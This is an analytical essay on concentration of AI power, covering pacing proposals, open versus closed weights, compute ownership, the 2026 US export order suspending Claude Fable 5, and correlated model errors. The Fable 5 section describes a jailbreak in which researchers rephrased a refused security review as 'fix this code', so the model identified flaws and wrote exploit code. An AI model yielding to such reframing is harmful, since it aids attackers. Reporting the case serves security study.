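In November, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay that gives the main reasons as better security for the weights and better alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

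The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a law, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would delay the automation of AI research by about two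 months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company can announce a long pause in one activity without slowing AI much.

The delay shows that a leading company can hold back part of its work without waiting for its rivals. It is weak evidence that a few companies can slow down together, since Anthropic acted alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier remark by Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Lifland also doubts that the American companies could slow down enough by themselves. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would probably have to join any agreement.

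### One project instead of several

If fewer competitors are safer, a single project might be safest. Hadshar and Davidson consider what would happen if western countries combined their work on AGI into one project, probably with close ties to the American government.

The main benefit of merging western developers into one project would be less racing among them. Combining their compute might also put the project further ahead of China, which would give it time to slow down at a dangerous stage. Neither benefit is certain. Teams within the project could still compete, and China might respond by combining its own projects and moving faster. A project that politicians created to beat China might also be hard to pause. Regulation could reduce racing without a merger, and separate companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.

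The main drawback is that the project would concentrate power further, raising the risk of an AI-enabled coup because no Western competitor could expose wrongdoing. Competing companies have to offer good products to survive. The project would face less of that pressure, so it would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. The government could require it to share access and accept outside checks, but a later government could abandon those rules.

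Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether a single project would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because of the danger from concentrated power. They call the paper a rough research note, and it contains no measurements that could settle the question. But it shows that going from several projects to one would remove safeguards as well as competition.

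Slowing AI development does not require having fewer developers. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would slow research, increase transparency and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan would rely on agreements and enforcement to prevent a race.

### The charge of regulatory capture

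David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture by using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Kahn reports that Sacks compared a possible AI regulator to the DMV, the American agency that licenses drivers, and warned of long queues for approval. Sacks also said that China would not accept the same limits. According to Sacks, Amodei believes that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize".

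Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain. He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. In his July statement, he also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

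These exemptions partly address the charge. A startup that builds a small medical model would be exempt from the rules for frontier developers. A company trying to catch up with Claude would face those rules just as it became a serious competitor, although by then it would already be spending heavily on training. Developers of the most capable open-weight models could have a harder time. If a model fails a safety test, Anthropic can add filters to its hosted service, but a developer that publishes weights cannot make users keep its filters. Depending on how regulators wrote the test, it could effectively ban these models, even though Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as a category.

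Kahn argues that safety rules need not destroy competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow many regulations. He admits that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but thinks the public is better off with food safety rules. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, which already has only a handful of competitors.

O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, defends the motives of those who want to slow AI down. He says he signed the letter because he agreed with it, and he believes the other signatories he knows are sincere. He may well be right, but sincere people can still support rules that benefit their employers.

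Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's power, but Karpf worries about a handful of lightly regulated companies, while Sacks worries that a regulator would harm competition.

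Amodei accepts that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much compute. He told his critics that open models only partly solve this problem, since their users need compute too.

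## The case that whoever owns the compute keeps control either way

Amodei's point about compute leads to a third view, that publishing a model's weights takes control away from its developer but gives much of it to the few companies that own most AI chips, because users still depend on them. If this is right, the dispute over open and closed models concerns only part of the concentration, and perhaps not the largest part.

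Suppose a hospital cancels its Claude subscription and downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot cannot withdraw or change that copy. But the model is too large for the hospital's own computers, so it rents AI chips from Amazon, which can raise the price or end the contract. Adapting the model to medical records would take more rented chips, and training a rival model from scratch would cost more than a hospital could afford.

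### Research on "open" AI

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) set out this argument in *Open (For Business)*, soon after Meta released its Llama 2 model. They examined the components of a large AI system, including software, compute, data and labour, to see which ones outsiders could inspect, reuse and build on. Anyone could download the main software tools and some large datasets, but compute was scarce, expensive and controlled by a handful of companies.

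Users still need compute to run a model long after its training ends. Widder and colleagues cited a rough estimate that running ChatGPT took more compute each week than all of the training for GPT-4, the model behind it. A financial firm estimated that Microsoft would have to spend $4 billion on infrastructure to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine. Both estimates are old and uncertain, but they illustrate why running a model on a large scale is expensive even when the copy is free.

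Even the free software tended to favour the owners of hardware. Meta and Google paid for the two main toolkits for building models, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Google designed TensorFlow to work well with its own TPUs, which it rents to customers. Most developers trained their models with CUDA, proprietary Nvidia software that supports only Nvidia's chips.

Public funding seldom ended reliance on the same large companies, because public research programmes usually rented their compute from them. Widder and colleagues found one exception in Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer where the BigScience project trained the open model BLOOM. A more recent exception is the Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public machines.

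Widder and colleagues acknowledged that the most open systems let other people examine and reuse them, and make some auditing possible. But they argued that openness alone cannot create real competition, and that large companies were using the language of openness to increase their market power and resist regulation. *Nature* later published a version of the paper as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

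*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, since many researchers cannot afford to run a large open-weight model. A company can also give away one component of an AI system while keeping another. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) reject the question of whether AI is "open" or "closed" because different parties control its components, from compute to labour.

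### The argument in 2026

In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an opinion article for the news site Truthout, Scott (2026) argues that two industry letters from July 2026, the statement on open weights and the employees' letter on pacing the frontier, would lead to the same result. AI would spread through society while a few companies kept the most powerful systems and the infrastructure.

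Nvidia leads the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead cloud computing. All four signed the open-weights statement. Scott does not think this required a secret agreement. A company such as Google can encourage everyone to use AI, sell them the computing power and still keep its best models private.

The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the quickest way to profit from AI is to sell more cloud services, so companies that own clouds gain whichever models succeed. A free model can even help them, because a customer who pays nothing for the weights has more left to spend on compute.

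*How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) similarly argues that even when European AI companies succeed, the value tends to flow to American AI labs and ultimately to the hyperscalers. In the Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), the researcher Cecilia Rikap says that attention to founders such as Elon Musk distracts from the roots of corporate power. Her book is mainly about Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

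These critics are not fully independent of one another, because West works at the AI Now Institute, which helped publish Kaltheuner and Saari's series. It is therefore notable that Amodei, who runs one of the companies they distrust, accepts much of their diagnosis. He did so in a post on X, which Ma (2026) dates to 15 August in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him of wanting Anthropic and the government to decide who gets powerful AI.

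In the post, Amodei argued that AI tends to concentrate power because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more compute and data. He wrote that open weights help somewhat but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power towards whoever has the most compute and chips, which he took to be roughly the frontier labs and perhaps the hardware makers.

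The remark suits Anthropic because it weakens a popular argument for its open-weight competitors. But Amodei also counted companies like his own among the powerful, and he called for institutions to constrain them. Konwinski, who supports openness, agrees about the cost. He writes that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that universities have almost no access to computing power on that scale.

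Amodei and the critics differ over who holds the power. Widder and colleagues stress ownership of the hardware, while Amodei includes labs that mostly rent it, such as Anthropic. The owner of a data centre decides whether to renew a tenant's contract, but a long contract can give the tenant control for years, so ownership alone doesn't determine who is in charge.

Governments can also have power over compute. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it can get American chips. If he is right, the US government can limit Chinese AI by restricting chip sales, even though it cannot stop Moonshot from publishing weights.

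### What owning chips does and does not control

The argument is strongest for frontier training, which needs a huge number of chips running for months. A company that cannot buy or rent that many cannot build a frontier model from scratch, however much it learns from other people's weights.

Once a model is trained, the owner of the chips it runs on has less control than a closed provider has. If Amazon doubles its price, the hospital can move its copy of Kimi to another cloud and get the same model there. The hospital may also be able to buy Claude through another cloud if Anthropic doubles the price, but Anthropic still decides which version is available and what it will refuse to do. Moving Kimi takes time and skilled staff, and a chip shortage could leave the hospital with no other cloud to move to, but having several possible suppliers is still better than depending on one.

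Selling a chip also gives less control than renting one out. Nvidia can refuse to sell the hospital its next generation of chips, but the hospital can keep using the ones it has bought. This makes smaller models an important exception. Two million open models were available on the Hugging Face platform by mid-2026, and many of them run on a laptop, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*

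Laptops are becoming more capable as well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) describes RTX Spark, a chip that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in May for running AI agents on the user's own device, which can perform a thousand trillion operations per second. Someone who owns a laptop with this chip does not have to rent computing power from a cloud company, although Nvidia and Microsoft profit from the sale. Scott accepts that individuals can run smaller models but argues that only large organisations have the data centres, private data and specialists to use AI on a large scale.

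Chinese open-weight models complicate the argument that whoever owns the compute keeps control, because they rank among the best even though Chinese companies own relatively few chips. Rented or smuggled chips and distillation from American models may each explain part of this. Even so, a company does not need to be among the largest chip owners to build a very good model.

### Alternatives that do not need to match the frontier

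Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen give the best reply to the compute-owner argument in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, a paper for the Decentralization Research Center from October 2026. They agree that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. But they found working alternatives at every other layer of AI, and they argue that these do not depend on matching the frontier.

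An alternative may therefore succeed without matching the best models. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' letters needs a model that does this reliably, on machines it can count on, and it may not matter that Claude is much better at mathematics. If most uses of AI are like this, many people can choose other models even when frontier AI is concentrated in a few.

The reply is weaker where people need AI to compete with other AI. A company defending itself against hackers who use a frontier model may need one of similar ability, and a model that is adequate now may soon fall behind as frontier models improve. The same is true for anyone trying to uncover a plot by a group with the most advanced systems, which is the danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about.

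Vance-Law and Bligen based their findings on 36 interviews with people who build or study alternatives, and on nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They also included three case studies written by the builders: OpenMined (which makes tools for using data without exposing it), the Ethereum Foundation (which supports the Ethereum blockchain) and Civic AI.

This is good evidence that alternatives exist, because a single working system built outside the largest companies shows that it can be done. Interviews are also a sensible way to learn how builders solved practical problems and which ones they still face.

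Thirty-six interviews cannot show how common the alternatives are or how well they would work for millions of people. Builders have reasons to describe their projects favourably, and a sample of builders and researchers may miss customers who tried an alternative and went back to a closed service. Someone would have to measure the systems' costs, failures and behaviour under attack to learn whether they are cheap, reliable or safe. The Decentralization Research Center exists to study decentralisation, so it may be more inclined to see promise in it.

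Vance-Law and Bligen add that most of the alternatives lie outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. This is a fair warning against burdening small projects with rules meant to control Claude or GPT. It also means the debate has produced little evidence on whether these alternatives are safe.

Widder and colleagues could accept nearly all of this. They said that only a few large companies could build *and* deploy large AI systems at scale, and they allowed for exceptions. The disagreement is over whether the layers that others can build give users meaningful control.

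### Two variables that change the answer

How much owning compute matters also depends on how the market develops. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, lays out four scenarios that differ in how much money it takes to build a competitive model and how interchangeable models become.

| Scenario | Money needed to build a competitive model | Are models interchangeable? | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
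| Generic AI | Little | Yes | Companies that build applications or reach customers |
| Brent Crude AI | A lot | Yes | Companies that own infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Little | Not in specialised fields | Companies with valuable data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | A lot | No | Frontier labs and large technology companies |

The compute-owner argument best fits Brent Crude AI, a scenario in which AI models become like crude oil. Oil is expensive to drill for, but buyers care little about which company pumped it. In this scenario, keeping the weights secret would give a developer little power, because customers could switch to an equivalent model. The companies that could afford the infrastructure would have the power instead.

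The weights matter much more in Big AI, where each new model needs more money than the last and does things its rivals cannot, so a closed developer can charge high prices and set the rules. Publishing the weights would remove much of that advantage, but most users would still have to rent chips to run the model.

In Generic AI, more companies can build good models, so the choice between open and closed models matters less for competition. It could still matter for safety, because outsiders need the weights to run some checks. In Specialized Frontiers, a hospital group with exclusive medical data might have more power in its field than a cloud company, and neither open weights nor cheap chips would change that.

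Gahntz concludes that compute and chip providers win in every scenario. This supports the critics' claim about where the money goes, but profit doesn't necessarily bring control. A chip maker can profit from selling to a thousand independent hospitals without being able to shut down any of their models. The danger is greater if the hospitals all rent from one cloud and cannot leave. Gahntz therefore recommends making it cheaper to switch clouds, requiring systems to work together, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

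The two variables are hard to predict. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla's finding that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of 6 to 50 in three years, but that does not make training frontier models cheap. A market crash might lower chip prices without helping small companies. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could use a crash to absorb their rivals, as happened with railways.

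Openness at one layer can also lead to concentration at another. The Brookings commentary *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how large technology companies used open internet standards to grow, then built closed services on top of them. Models that anyone can download could likewise end up inside a few companies' products.

### Where the three views disagree about facts

People who fear concentration, people who prefer a few guarded providers and people who worry mainly about compute disagree partly about values. But they also make different assumptions about five questions that evidence can help answer:

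- Does depending on a few providers do harm in practice? If customers can switch quickly and different models seldom fail together, the case against concentration is weaker.
- Can outsiders check a closed model well enough? If good access for auditors reveals the same faults as having the weights, publishing them adds less to safety.
- How close are the alternatives to the best closed models? The answer affects both their usefulness and the danger of releasing them, and it has to be specific to a task, since a small gap in programming may hide a large one in cybersecurity.
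- Are the alternatives safe? A hospital that escapes its dependence on Claude has gained little if its new model is easier to attack. Open weights could also help criminals more than they help defenders.
- Who can afford to run, build and test an alternative? If only the hyperscalers can, the compute-owner argument is largely right. If hospitals, universities and governments can pay for the models and tests they need, control can spread even while frontier training stays concentrated.

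## Whether reliance on a few providers creates single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. A popular closed model could be one if thousands of organisations lost it at the same moment, or if it made the same mistake for all of them. A real case of lost service occurred in June 2026, when an American government order took one of the world's best models offline for more than two weeks. The evidence on shared mistakes comes mostly from experiments.

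### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

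At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

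The order followed a complaint from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it much of its compute. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Elly Rostoum describes it in an article for CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States. The researchers showed Fable 5 some code with known security flaws and some with flaws they had planted. When the model refused to review the code for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. By Anthropic's account, this led it to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

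The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened before the letter arrived. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. According to Rostoum, the company also says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details.

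On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the next day.

### An export licence for a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually needs. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

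In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Given the models' reported ability to help attackers, Mayer Brown thinks that concern had some factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

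It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When a customer in London sends Claude a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's legal authority.

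If the department's interpretation is correct, it could apply to many other services. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI through the cloud could face a similar order, particularly if its product finds security flaws.

### Which backups would have worked

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud instead of buying it from Anthropic. They also lost Fable 5, because the order restricted access to the model no matter who hosted it. They may have waited longer to get it back, since on 30 June Anthropic promised only to restore access on the three clouds as quickly as possible.

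Some companies used Fable 5 without choosing to. A sales program or a coding tool may send requests to Claude in the background, and some are set up to switch to the newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to look for such hidden connections and check which model each would fall back on.

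All of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, and so did its competitors' models. So for most customers, the order meant going back to a slightly older model. A broader order would have left them with fewer choices. The table shows which backups would keep working for a customer outside the United States, assuming the backup is good enough for the job.

| Backup | Order against one new model, as in June | Order against every Anthropic model | Order against all American closed models |
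|---|---|---|---|
| An older Claude model | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The same model through another cloud | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Another American company's closed model | Works | Works | Fails |
| An open-weight model on an American cloud | Works | Works | Works, unless the order also covers the cloud |
| An open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Works | Works | Works |

Switching models can take much longer than changing a line of code. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company may first have to check the new model against its internal policies, customer commitments, data rules and industry regulations. A hospital that has tested one model on thousands of prescriptions cannot assume that another will do equally well. This was less of a problem in June because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. The same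 order against a model that hospitals had used for a year would have been much harder to cope with.

### Documented harm and feared harm

The best-documented harm is the interruption itself. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

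Some of the people who lost access were defending computer systems. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, many allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic showed the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity". Her reasoning is plausible, since defenders find and fix flaws in code every day, but it is a judgement and does not identify any attack that succeeded because Fable 5 was offline.

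Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think the danger lies mostly in the future. Basic security failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, still account for most successful break-ins, and a better AI model is no substitute for fixing them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also warns that attention to frontier models could distract from ordinary precautions. The June case is therefore strong evidence that a government can remove a leading model worldwide in one evening, but it provides little evidence of how much damage this would do.

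### The reaction in Britain and Europe

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some European politicians had long worried about an American "kill switch" for AI, and that with the order Washington had effectively used one for the first time. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

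Close allies got no better treatment than anyone else. Britain and the European Union both sought exemptions, according to Chandler's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (2026). The British government spent a weekend lobbying the White House and reportedly heard that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

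On 7 July the House of Commons science committee concluded that the UK "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called for a realistic plan to build national capabilities and said Britain could otherwise lose access "at the whim of its partners", as Grove reports in *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*.

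Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026) summarises an August Financial Times report that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent review of the effects of such a loss. The review covers how much British companies would lose if they went without a new frontier model for a few weeks while foreign competitors used it, and whether people abroad could use the newest models to find and exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone had fixed them. The security risk seems more serious, because a company can catch up after a few weeks with an older model, but an attacker may need only a few days.

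OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was affected as well as Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released the model only to vetted partners. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, from the newsletter informationmatters, puts the delay before general release at twelve days, compared with eighteen days without Anthropic's models. OpenAI's case was much milder because its customers did not lose anything they were already using.

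In September the White House went further and told American companies to stop sharing their newest models with British safety officials. Anthropic then restricted access to Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). For several weeks, a single government's decision limited what one of the world's main AI testing institutes could examine.

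The United States does not accept this kind of dependence for itself. A week before the order, the president directed national security agencies in a memorandum to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system they relied on. Just Security points out that the US government then made Anthropic do that to America's allies.

### A recall power without rules

The events of June can also count in favour of closed models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The model was offline within hours, as a safety regulator would have wanted if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said.

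Anthropic agrees that governments should have the power to block unsafe deployments. Its statement on the day of the order supported doing so through a legal process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay a few days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. The company objected to how the government used the power in this case.

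British MPs want a power of this kind too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the government's lack of power to restrict or halt deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. This is consistent with the science committee's complaint in July, since Britain could reasonably want to stop dangerous models at home without letting another country decide when its hospitals and companies lose access.

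Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but he calls it a "standardless export letter". The government had not said how dangerous a jailbreak had to be before it would withdraw a model, what evidence it needed or how a company could appeal. It also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write proper rules if the government wants to block and restore access to frontier models.

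Later evidence suggests that the recall removed little danger. Anthropic tested eight less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. An attacker could therefore have used one of those instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that it stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic might have made the same change without the recall, but the order certainly made it urgent.

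Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could supply some of the missing rules. It would measure how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could use the scale to order immediate recalls only in the worst cases, and give hospitals and other critical users some notice in the rest.

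### When the provider ends the service

A provider can also cut off a customer for its own reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic ended nearly all of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. News reports at the time suggested that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

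Windsurf kept Claude available by buying some capacity from other companies that hosted it and by letting users connect their own Anthropic accounts. Other hosts could help because Anthropic had cut off Windsurf but had not withdrawn the model. This was an ordinary commercial dispute that put no one's safety at stake, but Windsurf's product got worse within days because Anthropic expected a competitor to buy the company. The same could happen to a company that supplies software to a hospital.

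Financial regulators have considered the risk of many institutions depending on the same AI suppliers. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, named reliance on a few AI providers as a potential threat to the financial system. It returned to the problem in an October 2025 report on how authorities can monitor the use of AI in finance. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, published *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They listed the concentration of suppliers and the similarity of models among their concerns.

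Both bodies were describing what could happen rather than a crisis that AI had already caused. British authorities have recently paid more attention to cyberattacks. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority jointly warned companies about the cyberattack risks of frontier AI.

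Financial regulators worry that similar models could do damage even when every service is working. If fifty banks ask the same model to interpret the same bad news, they may all decide to sell the same bonds in the same hour. Each sale might be reasonable by itself, but together the sales could cause a crash.

### Why three checkers may be no better than one

Suppose a hospital uses three AI models to check prescriptions, and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous prescription reaches a patient only if all three models miss it. If their mistakes are independent, this happens with 0.0125% of dangerous prescriptions (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the three are copies of one model, they all miss the same prescriptions, so 5% reach patients, which is 400 times as many.

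Even a modest overlap in the models' mistakes makes joint failures much more common. Suppose each of the three models still misses 5% of dangerous prescriptions, but 1% are so misleading that all three miss them, and the models' other mistakes are independent. All three then fail together in slightly more than 1% of cases, about 80 times as often as if all their mistakes were independent. Out of a million dangerous prescriptions, about 10,000 would get through instead of 125.

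Researchers call the widespread use of the same or very similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can make a group worse off even when it is more accurate than what each member used before, and even when nothing goes wrong with it.

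In a small example, two companies each want to hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. A human recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm does better, ranking the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The companies choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

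- If both use the algorithm, one of them hires the good applicant unless the algorithm ranks that person last. They succeed 80% of the time.
- If each has its own recruiter, the company that chooses first succeeds 50% of the time. When it fails, the other company's recruiter takes a fresh look at the two remaining applicants and prefers the good one 65% of the time (50%, plus half of the 30%). Together they succeed 82.5% of the time.

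Both companies would do better if both went back to their less accurate recruiters, but neither has a reason to switch alone. Each has a 40% chance of getting the good applicant when both use the algorithm, and a company that switched back alone would have a 38% chance. Companies choosing an AI model may face a similar problem, since the best model for each company may not be the best one for all of them to share.

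### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on three sets of data:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University
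- ratings by 20 models of how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs, which made 1,800 pairs

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time. The average was 60%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random guessing.

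Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. But buying from different companies did not solve the problem, because more accurate models also agreed more. Kim and colleagues' figures for Helm imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would share about 60% of their wrong answers, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate would share about 74%.

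Some models with no obvious connection almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. One from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two. A customer who bought both as a precaution would have gained almost nothing.

These numbers measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They do not show how often two models are wrong together, which matters most to the hospital with three checkers. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, yet rarely both be wrong. Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is more tempting than the others. Official answers to exam questions are sometimes wrong, so two good models that are marked wrong may agree because both are right. This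 could explain part of the increase among better models.

The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. However, Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Goel and others that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Shared errors matter when developers use one AI model to check another's work, as many now do. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges and compared their marks with the correct answers. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. Some especially overrated models from their own company. A hospital that uses one Claude model to check another may therefore think its system is safer than it is.

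### What shared errors do in a job market

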